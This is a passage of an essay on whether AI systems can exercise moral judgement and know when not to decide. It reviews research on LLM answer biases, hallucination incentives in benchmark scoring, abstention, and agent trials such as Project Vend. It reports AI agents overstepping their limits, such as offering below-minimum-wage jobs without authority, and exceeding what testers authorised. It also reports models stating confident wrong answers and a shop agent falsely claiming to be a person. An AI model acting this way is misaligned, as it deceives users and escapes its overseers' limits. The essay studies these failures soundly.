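A rating of "more moral" records what a reader approves of under particular conditions. It combines whether the reader agrees with the conclusion, likes the prose and trusts the supposed author. It doesn't measure whether the advice would stay the same if the reader reworded the question, whether it would change if a decisive fact changed, or what would happen to someone who followed it. If two values really can't be measured on a common scale, a majority for one answer doesn't show that the minority made a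 mistake.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the distinction Haas and others draw between moral performance (producing acceptable answers) and moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). An LLM may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Asking it the same question in several ways can reveal this, whereas rating single answers can't.

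### Advice that depends on the wording

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the answers of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with those of 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, used reworded dilemmas and everyday conflicts from Reddit.

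The LLMs favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person who hates a job that helps many people. On questions of this kind, the LLMs chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

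Omission bias isn't always a mistake. Many moral theories hold that causing a death is worse than allowing one, and on such a theory the official has a reason not to order a move that will kill someone. But this is a weak defence of the LLMs' bias, because *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

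The other bias is a tendency to answer "no" however the question is worded, which no moral theory can justify. An official who asked such an LLM whether to move the residents, and then whether to leave them, could get "no" both times. On the Reddit dilemmas, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points between opposite phrasings, while the LLMs' shifted by 9.8 to 33.7.

Both biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them, but the version with only pretraining did not, and neither did a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Developers who reward the answers that users and staff prefer may therefore have introduced biases that most people don't have. *OMIT the Action* (2026) cautions that the study of omission bias relied on only 13 paired dilemmas and a few model families. Oh and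 Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change LLMs' verdicts, and concluded that some earlier findings about the models' moral views don't hold.

Newer models still have such biases, though in different forms. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. A "no" in these tests can reflect a model's judgment of the case, a bias towards the word "no", or a bias towards the last option. Huang separated these by varying the question, the order of the options and their labels. Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, to estimate their judgments without relying on yes-or-no answers.

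On Huang's measure of bias, a model that always answered "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" would score −1, and one that gave opposite answers to the two questions would score 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, of which the word "no" accounted for 0.70 and the order of the options for 0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08, so it would have passed the usual test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, the largest such effect in the study. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting and several with reasoning off. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias, and newer models weren't consistently better.

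The numerical ratings, however, were fairly consistent across different scales and wordings. Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had another LLM classify it. These decisions agreed well with the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. The models apparently do have fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, which is a better result than the 2025 study suggested, though stable leanings can still be wrong. Because a yes-or-no question can distort these leanings, the official should ask for a recommendation in free text and never rely on a single yes or no.

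### Scoring the reasoning

When a dilemma has several defensible answers, evaluators can grade how an LLM reaches its answer. *MoReBench* (2025) does this with 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. In another, an AI agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for grading the reasoning, with at least 20 for each dilemma. They weighted each criterion from −3 for a critical flaw to +3 for a critical strength. An LLM judge decided which criteria each response met.

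The benchmark doesn't appear to favour particular conclusions. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite choices, and the two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. A perfect score is 1, so even the experts' arguments missed many of the criteria.

The researchers graded the models' reasoning traces, the text a model produces before answering. On average, the 14 models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for logically integrating conflicting considerations, although the paper's text gives the latter as 41.5%. The best model, Qwen3-235B, met 65% of the logical criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 27%, despite its strong results in mathematics. Scores on the benchmark were almost uncorrelated with scores in mathematics or coding. Claude Opus 4.1 often recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps, which would be little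 use to an official who has to act quickly.

Some of these differences may reflect how much each model writes. Longer reasoning traces tend to meet more criteria, and smaller models often score higher than larger ones from the same company. For several commercial models, the researchers could see only summaries of their reasoning.

In a separate test of 150 dilemmas, the models had to reason within a given moral theory. They averaged 66% on Kant's ethics of duty and 65% on Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% on a theory that bases morality on bargaining between self-interested people. If one of these models ran a moral parliament, it would make a better case for some theories than for others, however many votes the official had given each.

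In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark underestimates LLMs because they write an essay about each case, whereas the philosophers listed everything a good essay might mention. When Zhu and Lazar asked LLMs to write such lists for 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 71% in its essays. GPT-5.4 covered 88% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human criteria were less general than the benchmark's own rules require. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average.

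This is good evidence that LLMs can identify what matters in a dilemma. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which tested eight models on 1,000 vignettes, also reaches an optimistic conclusion about that ability. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86% of the philosophers' points in its lists and scored only 53.5% for its essays. If a model that weak can list the considerations nearly as well as the best models, listing them is the easy part. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the list shows what a model knows, while the essay shows whether it can organise that knowledge into a reasoned answer. The official could probably write the list herself in ten minutes, but she would still have to decide about the woman who wants to stay.

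Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that most tests use cases in which someone has already highlighted the moral features. A real file on the care home would contain staff rotas, fire certificates and months of menus, and the one line that matters might be a night nurse's note that a resident had twice asked not to go back to hospital.

### Whether judging needs something at stake

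Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give certain decisions to computers, even if computers could make them. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning users' statements back into questions, and he was dismayed that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy with such programs. People understand one another partly because they have bodies, grow up in families and know they will die. A computer has no such life, so Weizenbaum thought its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. He also argued that because nobody knew how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that require wisdom.

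Better machines could overcome the objection that computers aren't wise, but the objection that they don't share human life applies to any computer, however good its decisions.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is the kind of calculation computers excel at. Judgement is dispassionate deliberation, grounded in ethical commitment and suited to the situation. Someone who judges treats her ideas as claims about the real world that may be wrong, and cares whether they are right. On this view, a system can correctly process a record of 80 residents without caring that the record is about 80 people. Smith thought existing methods weren't leading to machines capable of judgement, though he didn't claim such machines were impossible.

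*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current LLMs don't have it. The argument depends mostly on that condition, because a critic could define competence by the quality of decisions instead.

Having something at stake can improve a decision. An official who has lost a parent in a care home may notice things a stranger would miss, and one who will have to face the families has a reason to check the road. But a personal stake can also bias her. Suppose she gives deaths during an evacuation half the weight of drownings because only a drowning would lose her the job. Her break-even probability of flooding then falls from 10% to 5%. At a 7% chance of flooding, she would evacuate everyone, even though evacuating leads to one expected death and staying leads to 0.7. Because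 of this risk of bias, courts bar judges from cases in which they have a personal interest.

This reply answers the claim that a good judge needs something to lose, but it doesn't answer Smith, who wanted judgement to be dispassionate and by "commitment" meant concern for the truth and for other people. An impartial judge still cares whether she convicts an innocent person. The disagreement is over what such care would add to a machine that already checks its facts, notices the nurse's note and changes its advice when it should. One answer is that care makes judgement more reliable in situations nobody tested, because a person who cares keeps looking when no rule tells her to. The argument about brains and computers includes the question of whether deciding well also requires feeling.

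Having nothing to lose doesn't make an LLM neutral either. Cheung and colleagues traced biases to chatbot training. Those biases came from what companies rewarded, and companies have a lot at stake in what their chatbots advise.

### Competence, accountability and authority

Even if an AI system decided such cases better than officials, the home would still need someone to answer for the decision. If a resident dies on the bus, her family can demand reasons, an apology, compensation or a dismissal. An LLM can give reasons, though they may not be what produced its answer, but it can't pay compensation or lose a career. Somebody else has to take responsibility, whether the official who followed the advice, the operator who bought the system or the company that built it. Unless they agree beforehand who is responsible, each can blame the others.

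They may also blame the machine. In an experiment in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, people led to see more of a mind in an AI held it more responsible for a harm and the company less. The effects were small and only just reached significance in tests for a difference in one direction. Still, they suggest a company could gain from describing its product as a thinking colleague.

Authority is separate from competence and accountability. A wise stranger who walked into the care home would have no right to put anyone on a bus, even if he offered to take all the blame. The official has that right because the law gives it to her, and she keeps it when she makes an ordinary mistake. Lawmakers could give a machine authority too. Railways already let automatic systems stop a train without asking the driver. The objection to AI judges was also about whether anyone should give them the power to interpret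 vague laws.

Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate, roughly, if people who follow its instructions act on the reasons they already have better than they would by deciding for themselves. An accurate flood-warning system could meet this condition, because residents have reason to avoid drowning and its forecasts are more accurate than theirs. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. The choice between a safer week and a last week at home is probably one. If the two values are incommensurable, reasons alone don't settle the choice, so being better at following reasons doesn't entitle the official or a machine to make it for a woman who can decide for herself.

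Other residents have dementia and can't make the choice. A relative or an official usually has to make it for them, and may not know them well. An LLM that had read ten years of a resident's care notes might predict what she would have wanted more accurately than a nephew who visits at Christmas. That would be a good reason to require the nephew to read the prediction before he decides. It wouldn't be enough on its own to justify letting the LLM decide instead, because his legal authority may rest on his relationship to her as well as on what he knows.

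## Knowing when not to decide

The nephew may not know what his aunt would have wanted. He could ask the night nurse, wait until morning, when his aunt is more lucid, or leave the choice to a sister who visits every week. Humility and deference to other people's expertise, two of the skills in Johnson and colleagues' account of wisdom, would lead him to consider all three.

Putting off a decision has drawbacks too. Suppose the chance of a flood is 20%, and a gauge upstream will show at midnight whether the river will flood. Moving everyone now would cause one death, and letting them stay would cause two on average. If the official waits for the gauge, there is only a 20% chance that she will have to move the residents, but moving them in the dark would cause three deaths. Waiting would cause 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 deaths on average, so it is the best option. If a night move would cause more than five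 deaths, she should move everyone now. If no new information is coming, waiting only leaves her with the same choice and less time.

### When to answer and when to stay silent

A scoring rule shows how confident someone should be before answering. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and silence earns 0. Someone whose chance of being right is *p* can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is more than 0 when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If a wrong answer loses 4 points, she should answer only when she is more than 80% confident. At 90% she gains 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average, and at 70% she loses 0.5.

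The value of *k* depends on how bad a mistake would be. A wrong guess about tomorrow's menu does little harm, so the official can answer even when she is fairly unsure. If she has to say whether the bridge will hold a bus, *k* might be 99, so she should be 99% confident before she says yes.

She may also be able to ask someone. Suppose a phone call to the river authority always gets the right answer but takes *c* points off her score, leaving her with 1 − *c*. Calling is better than answering alone if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)(1 + *k*). With *k* at 4 and confidence at 90%, that limit is 0.5 points, so she should call if the deduction is smaller than that, even though she is confident enough to answer alone.

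The rule fails if confidence is badly calibrated. With *k* at 4, an LLM that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time will answer, expecting to gain half a point per question, but will lose half a point on average. One that reports 70% but is right 90% of the time won't answer, and will miss out on an average gain of half a point. Good calibration alone isn't enough. An LLM that reports 70% confidence on every question and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster who said 0.3 for every river, but under this rule it would never answer.

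### How scoring can train guessing

If wrong answers carry no penalty, *k* is 0 and so is the threshold. Any guess with some chance of being right then scores better on average than not answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason LLMs still "hallucinate", or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

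The team, most of whom work at OpenAI, reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right. If only right answers count, the second scores 64 and the first 60. If the scoring also deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, the first still scores 60, but the second scores 64 − 4 × 36 = −80.

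Some false statements originate in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but it can also make the model's estimates of its own accuracy less reliable. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers.

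Their remedy is to state the required confidence in each question and set the penalty to match. By the rule above, the penalty should be 1 point for a 50% threshold, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that no model will ever be 100% accurate because some questions have no available answer. It also says that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

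The mathematics of the incentive is sound, but it is less certain how much benchmark scores explain the behaviour of commercial models, because developers also train on other signals. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite research in which training on human preferences reduced hallucinations.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 questions in all. In one question, a user whose dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give her but doesn't mention her weight. Other questions contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also took ordinary maths and science problems and deleted the facts needed to solve them. They accepted any response that avoided a definite answer, including a request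 for the dog's weight.

The models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, nearly always abstained on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but on a set of medical questions they almost never abstained when they should have. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at knowing when not to answer. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics, their speciality. When a question lacked a necessary fact, they often invented it. Their reasoning traces contained more expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but it abstained no more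 often than before, and sometimes less.

Two pairs of models are a small sample, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. An LLM graded the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. But the researchers found further support in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The models abstained less after the stage that rewarded checkable answers.

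*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but their answers don't indicate when it isn't. The same may happen with borderline uses of vague words. Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often, without a significant increase in needless refusals, by adding a prompt that described when a model should not answer.

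### Agents that find conflicting evidence

An agent has more chances than a chatbot to discover that it is wrong, because it can search for evidence. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied what agents do when that evidence contradicts what the underlying model learned. They first asked each model questions without tools and kept the ones where it gave a wrong answer and stood by it. Then they ran the agent on those questions with web search and other tools. They measured whether it recognised a conflict, whether it followed up with a new search or calculation, and, when its final answer was wrong, whether it told the user about any remaining doubt.

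Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was good at detecting conflicts. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, it scored 90 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. It answered 55.2% of the 116 questions correctly, but acknowledged no uncertainty in any of its roughly 52 wrong answers.

The researchers then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. The next table shows the results on MoNaCo, a benchmark whose questions require information from dozens of documents.

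| Model | Wrong answers with stated doubt | With the instruction | Accuracy | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |

So these models can express doubt when asked, though accuracy fell in all three cases. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, which gives no credit to an agent that declines to commit to an answer. On some other benchmarks, accuracy stayed about the same or rose.

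The flagging measure covers only wrong answers, so an agent that expressed doubt about everything would get a perfect score. The instruction may therefore have made the agents more doubtful in general without making them better at spotting their mistakes. Some of the other figures rest on very few cases. For example, Claude Code flagged 50% of its wrong answers on GAIA, another benchmark, but it gave only two wrong answers there. The LLM that judged the responses agreed with the majority of three human judges only 70% to 72% of the time.

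### Whether a model's doubts are informative

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tests whether LLMs' unprompted hedges help distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, and answers without one were wrong 40.2% of the time.

One measure of hedging is how often a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Perfect hedging would score 1 and random hedging 0.5. The models scored 0.56. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, a user who relied on every unhedged answer would lose about 1 point per question (0.598 − 4 × 0.402 = −1.01).

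Some of the questions lacked the information needed to identify what they were about. The models sometimes asked for clarification, but when they answered instead, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. Only 27 of these 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed. An official who asked whether "the bridge" was safe could therefore get a confident answer about the wrong bridge.

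These results are about wording. Models may do better when a user asks for a number, since Cassi found LLMs' forecasts well calibrated, so the official would do better to ask for a probability than to judge from the tone of the answer. She would still need to know how often the system's past estimates on similar questions had been right.

### Metacognition as the weak link

Johnson and colleagues argue that current AI's main weakness is metacognition, especially the kind that coordinates different points of view. They cite studies in which LLMs invented answers instead of admitting ignorance, and misjudged their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. LLMs also give explanations that don't match the reasoning behind their answers, so their stated reasons for doubt may be as unreliable as a confident tone.

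They also cite evidence that LLMs can partly monitor themselves. When researchers feed back measurements of a model's internal activity, it can report and control some of that activity. LLMs can sort mathematics problems by the method needed and, on easier problems, tell whether a step went in the right direction. Some can decide when to stop searching for an answer. But most of these tasks have clear right answers, and none requires a model to notice that it has left out somebody's interests.

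The article sets out two views of how to improve metacognition, without choosing between them. The first is that better training may be enough. Developers usually reward a model's output, so it can learn to produce answers that please a judge for the wrong reasons. They could instead train it to recognise when a situation calls for humility and to act on that, or reward it only when both its strategy and its answer are right.

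On the second view, the design has to change. An LLM produces one word or part of a word at a time, and at each step information passes from earlier layers of the network to later ones but never back. It has no explicit plan for the text, although researchers have found some planning, such as choosing rhymes in advance when writing a poem. Developers might therefore need to add parts. One proposal is a checkpoint that stops the system when its confidence falls below a tested threshold and makes it seek outside verification. Another is a separate model trained to find faults in the LLM's reasoning.

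The evidence favours the first view for admitting ignorance, the simplest kind of metacognition. One instruction greatly increased how often GPT-5 acknowledged doubt, and one stage of training reduced how often the Tülu models abstained, both without a change of design. The point about layers is also weaker for reasoning models, which can reread and correct the text they have already written. But these studies didn't test whether a model can notice a missing point of view or choose between conflicting strategies, so they provide little evidence about whether training would be enough for those.

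Long reasoning has narrowed part of the gap between models and people by reducing the number of mistakes a model has to admit. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Claude Code's results on BrowseComp also show that a recent agent can recognise most conflicts in its evidence, and that its remaining weakness is in telling the user about them. Newer models may have improved at this, but Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6's successor, Claude Sonnet 5, only as a judge.

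To test the richer kind of metacognition, Johnson and colleagues suggest starting with the tasks psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. A model would get a social dilemma, or a choice between values that seem incommensurable, and reflect on what to do next. Human raters would score its reflections on criteria set beforehand. Other models could do the scoring if their scores matched the human raters'. Some cases should involve decisions that AI agents might face, such as whether to carry out an arguably unethical request. The test should also include cases in which hesitating is a mistake, since otherwise a model could score well by always asking for more time. Johnson and colleagues add that no benchmark can replace real-world experience, so people should introduce these systems slowly.

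### What AI advice does to human doubt

An AI system's failure to say "I don't know" would matter less if its users still said it themselves. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether they do in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see advice from an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that this model almost always got wrong.

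The table shows how often people declined to answer when no money was at stake.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% |

In the first four experiments people had to request the advice, and in the last it appeared automatically. In experiments 2 to 4, when no money was at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Since people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. Experiment 2 also measured confidence, which averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

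In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. This is the abstention rule with *k* = 1, so they should have answered only when they were more than 50% confident. In experiment 2, people without AI answered 79% of the questions and got about 42% of those right, so even they guessed too often. People with AI answered 98% and got about 17% of those right. They lost about 6 cents per question, while people without AI lost about 1 cent.

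Money made people more careful. In experiment 3 they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share they got right with AI rose from 11% to 16%. But they still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people with the same incentives but no AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues judge the choice to follow the advice by its outcome. They argue that it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and someone whose chatbot is usually right might reasonably trust it about a film. Their confidence is harder to excuse, since they had little reason to be so sure about details they couldn't check. The researchers haven't tested advice that is usually right, where answering more often could be correct, or decisions with more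 than a few cents at stake. Nor have they tested whether people keep more of their own doubt if they write down what they don't know before they see the advice, which the official could do in a minute.

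## Judgement over long tasks and in real use

The flood threatens for one night, but the official runs the care home all year. She has to decide which of a hundred problems deserves her attention this week. If she books buses in October and learns in December that they can't carry wheelchairs, she has to accept that the plan has failed and start again, even though she spent weeks on it. She also has to recognise when a plan is good enough to leave alone. She can hire people and spend money only within the limits of her job. She doesn't find out until March whether a choice she made in November worked, and by then much else has changed.

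Small mistakes also accumulate. Suppose the year's planning takes 200 decisions and she gets each one right 99% of the time. Her chance of making no mistakes is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If she catches and fixes nine out of ten of her mistakes, the chance that none remain is 82%. To do as well without catching any, she would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and exchanged text messages with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web and keep notes. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its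 balance fell below zero.

Anthropic judged the results itself and concluded that it would not hire Claudius. The agent was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for harmful items. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For about a day it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

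One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius acknowledged the problem and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent, Claudius, now had software for tracking customers, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Its prompts made it check prices and delivery times before it gave a quote. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic thought forcing the agent to follow procedures was one of the most effective changes.

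The company also added a second agent as Claudius's boss to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. The supervision did not help much because both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses.

Some of the remaining mistakes concerned what the agents were allowed to do. Both were ready to fix a price in advance for a large January delivery of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to employ anyone. In other tests during 2026, agents from more than one company went beyond what their testers had authorised, so newer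 and more capable models don't necessarily show more restraint.

Anthropic can't tell which change made the shop profitable, because it changed the models, tools and instructions together, and the staff had also grown tired of asking for discounts. It also didn't test a human shopkeeper on the same customers, many of whom were trying to trick the agent. A new human manager might also have given away a few metal cubes, but would probably have stopped after agreeing to.

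### Six days of research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a harder task, with more resources and expert judges. They took the main question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. Because neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

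Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate computing power for experiments, and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, so the agents went wrong later, when deciding what to do with those ideas.

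The agent working on personas planned to spend about 42 hours exploring different methods but settled on one after 5 hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it started writing a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

A small failed test is weak evidence against an idea. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of working, and a quick test fails 60% of the time if the idea works and 95% if it doesn't. After one failure, the chance that it works falls to (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95), or about 21%. A researcher with four days left should probably run a bigger test before giving up.

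The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were weak. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished document, and it never accepted one. It raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again. Both also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the others. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the AI reviewer's verdicts may not show skill, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

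Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. As a check, the team gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software. It made the opposite mistake by using up its budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It also failed to make an original contribution, although it found real data for its experiments, whereas the first agents had relied mostly on artificial data.

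There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own methods. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative conclusion. The original authors had worked for months, and nobody asked a person to answer either question in six days. The scores therefore show that the agents fell short of the conference's standard, but not that a skilled researcher would have done better in the same time.

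Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have affected how they read the agents' logs. According to their own summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team spent over a hundred hours on those logs. They also published the reviews. Before the experiment, they asked twelve collaborators to predict the results, and the median estimate for the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered another question were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

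A larger study from November 2026 found a similar divide. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents' research was rigorous but less novel than human work, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026). Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

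So agents can notice some of their mistakes and admit them. But most of these experiments used small language models. Anyone could check a result by rerunning the code, though that wouldn't show whether the question was worth asking.

### Hassabis and the August report

In August 2026 the Italian site TecnoAndroid reported that a new study had found that AI lacked judgement, especially about when to persist with an approach and when to abandon it. The site said that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had reached the same conclusion, and that later versions of AI would not simply fix the problem.

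The article doesn't name the study, but its description fits the paper by Kirgis and colleagues, dated 10 August, and closely resembles R&D World's account of that paper, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. It is probably the same study, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The paper also doesn't support the claim that the fault will last. In trial runs with reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.8 made the same kinds of mistakes but reviewed the literature less thoroughly and wrote much worse. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

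Hassabis's own remarks are more hopeful than the article suggests. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he said AI needed to get better at long-term planning and at learning from experience, and described current models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world". He also said that the ability to formulate the right questions separates "great scientists from good scientists". ECO's *Hassabis defende que criatividade humana continua essencial na era da IA* (2026) reports that in October he told a conference in Dublin that asking the right question is even harder than finding the answer, and that people still ask the questions.

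But Demis Hassabis doesn't expect this to last long. In February he thought AI that rivals human intelligence was five to eight years away. By late October he had cut his forecast to two or three years, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). His company builds these systems, so he knows them well but also has a stake in how people see their future.

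His point about frozen models matters most when results arrive late. The official can remember in November what went wrong last March. A model can't learn this way once its training has ended, though an agent can write notes and read them later. But notes may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, played a complex board game 30 times and wrote down what they had learned, but didn't get any better at it.

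### Treatment decisions

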